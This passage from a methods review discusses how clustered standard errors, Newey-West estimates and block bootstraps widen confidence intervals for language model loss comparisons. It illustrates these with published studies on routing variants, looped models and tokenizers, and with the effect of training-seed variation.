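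For the four articles above, the totals expected at −0.03 nats per token are −60, −120, −30 and −90. The actual totals differ from these by −20, −80, +40 and +60. The squares of these differences add up to 12,000, so the standard error is √12,000/10,000 = 0.011 nats. With so few articles, the interval needs the same corrections as a bootstrap of four blocks, a factor of √(4/3) and a multiplier of 3.18. It runs from −0.070 to 0.010.

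Miller instead writes the formula as the ordinary variance of the mean plus the products of the deviations of all pairs in the same group. The two versions agree, apart from a negligible term, because squaring a sum produces these squares and products. Every pair of tokens within a document gets full weight, however far apart they are, and pairs from different documents get none. If the values in a group are uncorrelated, the products cancel on average and leave the ordinary standard error, while if they are identical, each group counts as a single value.

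Miller applied the formula to the scores of Anthropic's models on three question-and-answer tests. DROP asks several questions about each passage, MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and RACE-H consists of reading-comprehension questions from exams. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Effective number of questions |
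|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

The ratio is small for RACE-H partly because a passage has only about three questions, compared with 16 in DROP. The correlation within passages also seems much weaker, roughly 0.1 instead of 0.5 when estimated with the equal-group formula. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading-comprehension tests in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow. These ratios are for a single model's scores, so they don't measure how much clustering would widen an interval for a paired loss difference.

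Several later works build on Miller's formulas. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model to extend them to comparisons of more than two language models. The mixed-effects model assumes that one variance, the same for all passages, describes what questions about the same passage have in common. Miller's formula doesn't need this assumption and remains correct if the questions on some passages are much more alike than those on others. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function that resamples whole groups.

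*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases and resamples whole questions. It cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

The main objection to clustered standard errors is that they can be unreliable in small samples. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups, which WikiText-103 only just meets. It also cites false alarm rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested Miller's method on simulated groups of questions and favours a Bayesian interval for small tests. That interval comes from a model of right and wrong answers in which accuracy varies from group to group, so losses would need a different model.

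### Newey-West standard errors

The Newey-West standard error is for series without known groups. Let cₖ be the sample covariance at lag k, which is r(k) times the variance of the values. An estimate of the variance of the mean that adds up the cₖ with equal weights to some maximum lag M can be negative, as it is for the earlier series of twelve window differences when M = 6.

Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, solved this problem with weights that decline in a straight line:

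squared standard error = (1/n) × [c₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/(M + 1)) cₖ]

where the sum runs over the lags from 1 to M. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) points out a second benefit. Covariances at long lags, which are the least precise, have the least influence.

Blocks of length b give lag k a weight of 1 − k/b, so the weights are identical if M = b − 1. Blocks of five, for example, correspond to M = 4. One can see the connection by working with blocks directly:

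1. Subtract the overall mean from every value.
2. Take every run of b consecutive places, including runs that extend beyond either end of the series, and put zeros in the empty places.
3. Add up each run, square the sums, and divide their total by n × b.

Two values k places apart appear together in b − k of these runs, so the result is exactly the bracket in the Newey-West formula. It can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. *Variance Estimation with Dependence and Heterogeneous Means* (2026) also proves that it can't be negative, using the frequencies in the series.

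The moving block bootstrap leaves out blocks that would extend past the ends of the series, while the circular block bootstrap completes them with values from the opposite end. Only these differences matter, and they become negligible in long series. In *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays*, Gonçalves and White (2001) give an exact formula for the moving-block variance, with special weights for values near the ends, and describe it as approximately equivalent to Newey and West's estimate.

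The variance formula and the bootstrap agree well even on the twelve differences. The covariances of the differences, in squared hundredths of a nat, are 9 at lag 0, 6.33 at lag 1 and 2.33 at lag 2. With M = 2 the bracket is 9 + 2 × (0.667 × 6.33 + 0.333 × 2.33) = 19, and the standard error is √(19/12) = 1.26 hundredths, or 0.0126 nats. The three bootstraps with fixed blocks of three gave standard errors between 0.0122 and 0.0134 nats.

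Comparing the bootstrap standard error with the Newey-West figure is a useful check on a program. With 10,000 resamples, the random draws change the bootstrap standard error by only about 0.7%. If the two figures differ by much more than that in a long series with many blocks, the code probably contains a mistake, such as drawing blocks separately for the two models.

Agreement between the methods doesn't show that either is right, because they have the same weaknesses. If M is too small, the Newey-West interval is too narrow by the same amount as the block interval. A reasonable choice of M is the Politis–White block length minus one. Gonçalves and White also prove that changes in the expected value along the series, as in the example with news and poems, add a spurious term to the block bootstrap variance. The Newey-West estimate has the same problem.

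### What the bootstrap adds

For a plain mean difference in a large test set, resampling whole documents adds little over the variance formulas, just as the bootstrap adds little for independent values. The formulas are also faster and always give the same answer on the same data.

In smaller samples, the bootstrap can show that the normal approximation behind the variance formulas is poor. If two of 60 articles have very large differences in favour of one model, the resampled means are skewed and the percentile limits lie at unequal distances from the observed mean, whereas an interval of ±1.96 standard errors is always symmetric. A skewed result is also a reason to look at the unusual articles.

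The greater benefit of the bootstrap is that the same code works for other statistics, such as the median difference between documents, the gap in perplexity points or a model confidence set. Each would otherwise need its own formula, but with the bootstrap an analyst only has to recalculate the statistic in every resample.

The effective sample size for a mean cannot simply be reused for quantiles. *The Exceedance Design Effect* demonstrates this with its 946 documents, using cutoffs below which 50% to 95% of sentence scores should fall. Each of 4,000 repetitions drew whole documents totaling about 1,000 sentences, set the cutoff from them, and measured the share of all sentences that fell below it. The variation in this share gave the effective sample size.

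| Share below the cutoff | Correlation within documents | Effective sentences, formula | Effective sentences, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 311 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 497 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 575 | 621 |

The same 1,000 sentences thus had an effective sample size of between 217 and 621. The correlation in the table measures whether two sentences from the same document tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, not how their scores correlate.

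High scores can cluster even when scores overall are almost uncorrelated. In the reading test with 1,204 paragraphs, the scores of questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of about zero, but the correlation for whether a score was in the top 10% was 0.064. Language models' losses could behave the same way, with very high losses clustering in a few documents even if ordinary losses hardly do. A document bootstrap of the 95th percentile of the losses would account for this clustering, but a correction based on the correlation of the losses would miss it.

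## How much wider the intervals become in published comparisons

Very few studies of test losses seem to report both a block interval and one that assumes independence for the same loss differences, although comparing the two shows directly how much serial correlation matters. Ternovtsii and Bilak do, and their block intervals were at most 1.09 times as wide as the intervals that assumed independence. That figure comes from only 50 batches of text and depends on how much text each batch contains, so it is weak evidence that serial correlation is a minor problem.

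### Five routing variants on WikiText-103

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained mixture-of-experts models with 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 tiny sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They wanted to know whether the routing method affects the final loss, and compared five variants:

- Wide picks twelve experts at once.
- Deep picks four experts, updates the token's internal representation and picks again, for three rounds in all.
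- Magnitude is Wide with a learned factor that scales the experts' output.
- Asymmetric uses one, two or four rounds, depending on the layer.
- Decoupled is Deep with separate routing weights for each round.

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained all five variants on WikiText-103 for 50,000 steps, about 14 passes through the text. For each pair of variants, they subtracted the losses on 50 validation batches and resampled the differences 10,000 times. The table shows their independent 95% intervals. The last two columns, calculated from these rounded figures, show how many times as wide the intervals would have to be to change each verdict. The first verdict changes when the 95% interval reaches zero, and the second changes when the 90% interval reaches the equivalence margin of ±0.03 nats.

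| Pair | Difference (nats) | Independent 95% interval | Widening to reach zero | Widening to reach the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide − Deep | −0.023 | −0.031 to −0.015 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Wide − Magnitude | −0.004 | −0.010 to 0.003 | includes zero | 4.8 |
| Wide − Asymmetric | −0.020 | −0.027 to −0.012 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Wide − Decoupled | −0.007 | −0.016 to 0.001 | includes zero | 3.2 |
| Deep − Magnitude | 0.020 | 0.012 to 0.026 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
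| Deep − Asymmetric | 0.004 | −0.004 to 0.011 | includes zero | 4.1 |
| Deep − Decoupled | 0.016 | 0.008 to 0.024 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Magnitude − Asymmetric | −0.016 | −0.023 to −0.009 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Magnitude − Decoupled | −0.004 | −0.011 to 0.004 | includes zero | 4.1 |
| Asymmetric − Decoupled | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.020 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Six pairs differ significantly, and all six differences would remain significant if the intervals were one and a half times as wide. Every finding of equivalence would also hold, except the one between Wide and Deep. Modest serial correlation would therefore change very little in this study.

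The validation batches follow one another in the text, so Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated the equivalence tests with blocks of 5 and 10 batches. Across all pairs and both block lengths, the intervals widened by a factor of at most 1.09, with blocks of 5. Squaring this factor gives a variance inflation factor of 1.19, which would make the 50 batches equivalent to 42 independent ones. If the differences followed the first-order autoregressive model, their lag-1 correlation would be 0.19/2.19, or about 0.09.

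### What fifty batches can reveal

Fifty batches provide only ten blocks of 5 or five blocks of 10. As in the earlier example with 50 values, the ratios for uncorrelated batches would then average only about 0.96 (give or take 0.15) with blocks of 5 and 0.90 (give or take 0.2) with blocks of 10. Blocks of 5 also miss part of any correlation. Allowing for both effects, an expected ratio of 1.09 with blocks of 5 corresponds to a lag-1 correlation of about 0.16, and the correct interval would be 1.18 times as wide as the one that assumes independence.

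There is also a bias in the other direction, because 1.09 is the largest of many ratios. For independent batches and blocks of 5, a normal approximation puts the largest of ten ratios between 1.1 and 1.2, so the reported maximum is not evidence of correlation.

This is only weak evidence that correlation is absent. Suppose one pair's differences had a lag-1 correlation of 0.3, which requires intervals 1.36 times as wide. Blocks of 5 would then give a ratio of about 1.2 on average, and a ratio below 1.09 in about a quarter of such cases. Ten pairs provide more evidence than one, but these ten all come from the same five models and the same set of batches. Neither block length would reveal correlation that extends over dozens of batches.

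The length of the batches probably matters more than any of this. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't state the length of their validation batches, but the validation set has 217,646 words and punctuation marks, so 50 non-overlapping batches can average at most 4,353 each, slightly more than the average article's 3,627. Their training batches had 8 sequences of 512 tokens (4,096 in total), which would be about the right size.

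Suppose that batches and articles have the same length and that all variation comes from differences between articles. Each batch then takes a share w of its tokens from one article and 1 − w from the next. Its variance is proportional to w² + (1 − w)², which averages 2/3 over all possible values of w. Its covariance with the following batch is proportional to w(1 − w), which averages 1/6. The correlation between neighbouring batches is therefore 1/4, and more distant batches are uncorrelated because they share no article. This inflates the variance by a factor of 1.5, so the interval needs to be √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as wide.

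Under these assumptions, differences between articles could produce a ratio of at most 1.22, because each batch already contains most of an article's correlation. Blocks of 5 would give an average ratio of only about 1.13, compared with 0.96 without correlation. This difference is about as large as the chance variation in one pair's ratio. The effect could be larger with smaller batches or articles of very unequal length.

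### The pair at the edge of the margin

Ternovtsii and Bilak give both kinds of 90% interval only for Wide and Deep, the pair with the largest difference:

| Method | 90% interval (nats) | Width | Ratio to independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.030 to −0.017 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Blocks of 5 | −0.031 to −0.019 | 0.012 | 0.92 |
| Blocks of 10 | −0.030 to −0.019 | 0.011 | 0.85 |

At this precision, the block intervals are no wider than the interval that assumes independence. Rounding alone could change either ratio by about 0.15, but the intervals get narrower as the blocks get longer, as we would expect if the small number of blocks were the main influence.

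Ternovtsii and Bilak count the pair as equivalent under all three methods. This is a mistake for blocks of 5, where the lower limit of −0.031 lies outside the margin of ±0.03, so only nine of the ten pairs meet their criterion at that block length. The lower limits from the other two methods round to −0.030 and could lie inside or outside the margin.

The interval crossed the margin because it shifted rather than widened. Its midpoint is −0.025 with blocks of 5 and −0.0235 with independent resampling, while the observed difference is −0.023. A moving-block bootstrap without recentring can cause such a shift. For 50 values and blocks of 5, the typical shift is about a quarter of a standard error, which here is 0.001 nats. Skewed block means are another possible cause. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't state which kind of block they used, so the cause is unknown.

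Centring the same interval on the observed difference gives −0.029 to −0.017, which is inside the margin. But with ten blocks, the interval also needs a Student-t multiplier and the factor √(10/9), which together widen it by 17% and move its lower end back to −0.030. Fifty batches are too few to decide whether the two models are equivalent by this standard.

A standard linear router, with over five times as many routing parameters, had a loss 0.033 nats lower than Wide's, with a 90% interval from −0.041 to −0.025. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this difference as clearly outside the equivalence band. The whole interval is below zero, so the linear router is better, but the interval contains −0.03, so the true advantage could be smaller than the 0.03-nat margin.

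### Looped language models and a much larger test set

Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, compared two methods of training looped language models for the same amount of time. These models pass each text through the same layers several times to gain depth without extra parameters. Training adjusts the weights by tracing errors backwards through these repetitions. Tracing them through only the last four repetitions instead of the last eight makes each update faster, so about 22% more updates fit in the same time. The models had 144 million parameters, and the comparison used over ten million test tokens.

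Their test set consists of 10,485,760 tokens of educational web text, with one stored loss for each batch of 8,192 tokens. They grouped the 1,280 batches into 80 non-overlapping blocks of 131,072 tokens and resampled the blocks 20,000 times, drawing the same blocks for both models. The differences below are the loss with four repetitions minus the loss with eight, so a negative value means the loss was lower with four.

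| Training budget | Seed | Difference (nats) | 95% block interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1102 | −0.01997 | −0.02060 to −0.01937 |
| 1× | 1103 | −0.01501 | −0.01550 to −0.01452 |
| 1× | 1104 | −0.01820 | −0.01886 to −0.01755 |
| 2× | 1104 | −0.00630 | −0.00684 to −0.00576 |
| 4× | 1102 | −0.00096 | −0.00156 to −0.00036 |
| 4× | 1104 | 0.00383 | 0.00326 to 0.00437 |

Shen and Li repeated the analysis with 160 blocks of half the length and 40 blocks of twice the length, and all six intervals stayed on the same side of zero. Documents in the pool the test text comes from average 1,022 tokens, so a block holds about 128 of them. This is long enough to keep nearly all the within-document correlation inside a single block.

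These results don't give a widening ratio, because Shen and Li report no independent intervals and give the intervals for 160 and 40 blocks only in a separate data file. The unchanged signs do give a loose bound. The interval closest to zero, for seed 1102 at the largest budget, would reach zero if it were 1.6 times as wide, so doubling the block length must have widened it by a factor of less than 1.6.

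A later analysis in the same work uses blocks of 65,536 tokens, but mostly for a different quantity, the change in the loss difference from the 1× to the 4× budget. For seed 1102, the interval for this change extends 0.00076 nats to each side. Combining the two intervals in the table as if their errors were independent gives 0.00086 nats. The shorter blocks may have narrowed the interval, and the errors at the two budgets may partly cancel because both comparisons use the same text.

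The same analysis also covers two new seeds at the 4× budget, whose intervals extend 0.00054 and 0.00047 nats to each side. The two 4× intervals in the table extend about 0.00060 and 0.00056 nats. The intervals from the longer blocks are about 14% wider on average, but the two pairs come from different models, and the widths in the table vary by a third even with a single block length.

A reader would need only the standard deviation of the 1,280 batch differences to calculate the widening ratio. For seed 1102 at the 4× budget, the block interval implies a standard error of 0.00031 nats. Independent batches would give the same standard error if their differences had a standard deviation of 0.011 nats. If the actual standard deviation were 0.0055 nats, the block interval would be twice as wide as one that assumes independence.

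Block intervals seem more likely to be nearly the same width as intervals from independent batches. A batch of 8,192 tokens holds about eight average documents, so resampling single batches would miss only about 4% of the variance that comes from correlation within documents. If neighbouring documents are unrelated, block intervals should be about 2% wider. They could still be several times as wide as intervals from independent tokens.

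### Ratios from other kinds of evaluation

Other recent studies of test losses resample larger units and don't report the independent interval. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) compares two ways of training recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory. It resamples whole documents, so all windows from a document stay together. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* resamples windows and gives no interval for single tokens. These choices are sensible, but readers can't tell how much the unit affected the interval's width.

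Ratios are easier to find for measures other than test loss. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by the research ideas they propose, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons, six for each of 200 sets of background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals for the models' ability scores by factors of 1.11 to 1.27. For groups of six, the equal-group formula gives correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.12 within a set. Both methods produced the same most common ranking.

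*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports much larger ratios from tests in which language models play strategic games. It compares a textbook interval for proportions with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of trials that share a game and an experimental condition. The bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide for single models and 7.6 times as wide for all models together, corresponding to variance inflation factors of 17 and 58.

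Correlation between trials may explain only part of this. The groups differ in their experimental conditions, so their results would differ even if every trial were independent. Resampling groups treats the conditions as a random sample from a larger population of conditions. As in the example with news and poems, this is right for conclusions about conditions in general, but it overstates the uncertainty about the specific conditions tested.

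### Variation between training runs

All these intervals are calculated for fixed trained models. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Two Wide models differed by 0.013 nats, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.021, so the difference was significant even though only the seed had changed. Two Deep models differed by only 0.003 nats, and that interval included zero.

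The typical interval in this study extends 0.008 nats to each side. Widening it by 9% adds 0.0007 nats, while changing Wide's seed moved the loss by 0.013, about eighteen times as much. The perplexities for all three seeds show what this can do to a ranking:

| Variant | Seed 42 | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 33.93 | 34.35 | 34.37 | 34.22 |
| Decoupled | 34.05 | 33.95 | 34.14 | 34.05 |
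| Magnitude | 34.11 | 34.17 | 34.02 | 34.10 |
| Asymmetric | 34.59 | 34.49 | 34.72 | 34.60 |
| Deep | 34.62 | 34.67 | 34.67 | 34.65 |

Wide is the best variant with seed 42 but only third on average. Its lead over Deep shrinks from 0.020 nats to 0.013, well inside the equivalence margin. The lead disappears on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where mean perplexity over three seeds each was 34.25 for Wide and 34.22 for Deep.

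Including the variation between seeds would make the interval roughly twice as wide. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.007 nats for Wide and 0.001 for Deep, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007 from the seeds alone. The standard error from the text is 0.004, and the square root of the sum of the squares is about 0.008. Three runs per variant are too few for a precise figure, but for this pair the seeds widen the interval far more than the correlation between batches does.

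The imbalance is greater in Shen and Li's study because their test set is so large. At the 4× budget, both block intervals exclude zero, but four repetitions are better with seed 1102 and eight are better with seed 1104. Two other seeds gave differences of 0.0062 and 0.0031 nats in favour of eight. The standard deviation over the four seeds is 0.0030 nats, about ten times the standard error from the text.

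If we treat the four differences as a sample of training runs, their mean is 0.0030, with a Student-t interval from −0.0017 to 0.0078. So at this budget we know which of the two trained models is better in each pair, but not which training method is better in general. At the 1× budget, all five seeds favour four repetitions, and the same calculation gives an interval from −0.020 to −0.011. Shen and Li conclude that the advantage of four repetitions shrinks as the budget grows, which happened with every seed they tested. They do not conclude that it always reverses.

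Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, found a reversal in a comparison of tokenizers. A bottom-up tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging short pieces of text, while a top-down one starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. Either kind can aim for short token sequences or for a high likelihood of the text. Different tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens, so Yavuz and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte of the original text. They trained models with a billion parameters on English text, using three seeds for each tokenizer:

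| Tokenizer | Search and aim | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | bottom-up, short sequences | 0.7795 | 0.7787 | 0.7787 | 0.7790 |
| TopDownComp | top-down, short sequences | 0.7819 | 0.7817 | 0.7813 | 0.7816 |
| BottomUpLL | bottom-up, likelihood | 0.7833 | 0.7789 | 0.7787 | 0.7803 |
| UnigramLM | top-down, likelihood | 0.7872 | 0.7871 | 0.7873 | 0.7872 |

BottomUpLL has a lower average loss than TopDownComp over the three seeds, but a higher loss with seed 42, the seed that Yavuz and colleagues used for their confidence intervals. The ranking reverses because of a single unusual run with that seed.

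Those intervals come from resampling 47,384 documents and are very narrow. For BottomUpLL and UnigramLM, the difference with seed 42 was −0.0039 bits per byte, with an interval from −0.0041 to −0.0037. The other two seeds gave −0.0082 and −0.0086. Serial correlation can't explain the gap between seeds, because the method already keeps whole documents together and the interval would have to be over twenty times as wide to reach the other two values. Yavuz and colleagues give no interval for BottomUpLL against TopDownComp, but one of similar width would have excluded zero and favoured the tokenizer that is worse on average.

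*Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026), a study of tokenizers that includes Tagalog, set a rule in advance for claims about why one tokenizer works better. Such a claim needs a significant result over test examples and a difference between methods that is larger than the spread between seeds. The study averages each example's score over the seeds before resampling. This makes the estimate less dependent on any one run, but the interval still leaves out the variation between runs. With three seeds, the Student-t multiplier for that variation is 4.30, so the study uses its seed intervals only descriptively.

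Even recalculating the loss of the same model can change it slightly, because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. In *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth*, the perplexity of the uncompressed model varied by up to 0.45% depending on whether the program processed 64 tokens at a time or one. That variation is nearly as large as the half-percent difference the study found between two compression methods, and it is the reason for testing all methods in the same mode.

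### Why 1.09 is not a general constant

The table lists the available ratios, including those for Liu and Peng's speech recognition systems and Miller's question-and-answer tests. A dash marks an independent interval or number of groups that the study does not report.

| Study | Measure | Independent unit | Larger unit | Number of larger units | Widening ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | loss difference | batch | 5 batches | 10 | at most 1.09 |
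| Ternovtsii and Bilak | loss difference | batch | 10 batches | 5 | at most 1.09 |
| Shen and Li | loss difference | – | 131,072 tokens | 80 | – |
| Yavuz and colleagues | difference in bits per byte | – | document | 47,384 | – |
| Liu and Peng | difference in word error rate | utterance | conversation | 235 | 1.6 |
| Liu and Peng | difference in word error rate | utterance | speaker in a meeting | 135 | 2.3 |
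| Miller | score of one model | question | passage or problem | 250 to 1,045 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | ability score | comparison | literature set | 200 | 1.11 to 1.27 |
| *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* | proportion | trial | game and condition | – | 4.1 (median), 7.6 (pooled) |

Only the first two rows compare block and independent intervals for test losses, and they come from the same 50 batches. A ratio from one study doesn't apply to another, mainly because it depends on which unit the independent interval resamples. Suppose the loss differences of any two tokens in a WikiText article have a correlation of 0.005, and every article has 3,627 tokens. Resampling single tokens would understate the variance by a factor of 1 + 3,626 × 0.005, or about 19, so the correct interval would be 4.4 times as wide. For the same models,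 text and true uncertainty, the calculation with shared articles gives a ratio of 1.2 when the unit is a batch as long as an article.

Document length matters in the same way. The books and scientific documents that Lufkin and colleagues used have about 131,000 tokens, or 32 batches of 4,096. If the differences for any two batches from the same document had a correlation of 0.2, the variance inflation factor would be 1 + 31 × 0.2 = 7.2, and intervals that treat batches as independent would have to be 2.7 times as wide. Blocks of five batches would capture about a quarter of that variance, so a study that used them would report intervals only about 1.3 times as wide.

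The ratio also depends on the models being compared. Two routing variants of one architecture, trained on the same text, probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the difference between their losses may vary little from article to article. That difference would vary more with topic if one model were trained mainly on program code and the other on encyclopedia articles. On the same WikiText batches, their loss differences could be much more strongly correlated from one batch to the next, which would make the ratio larger.
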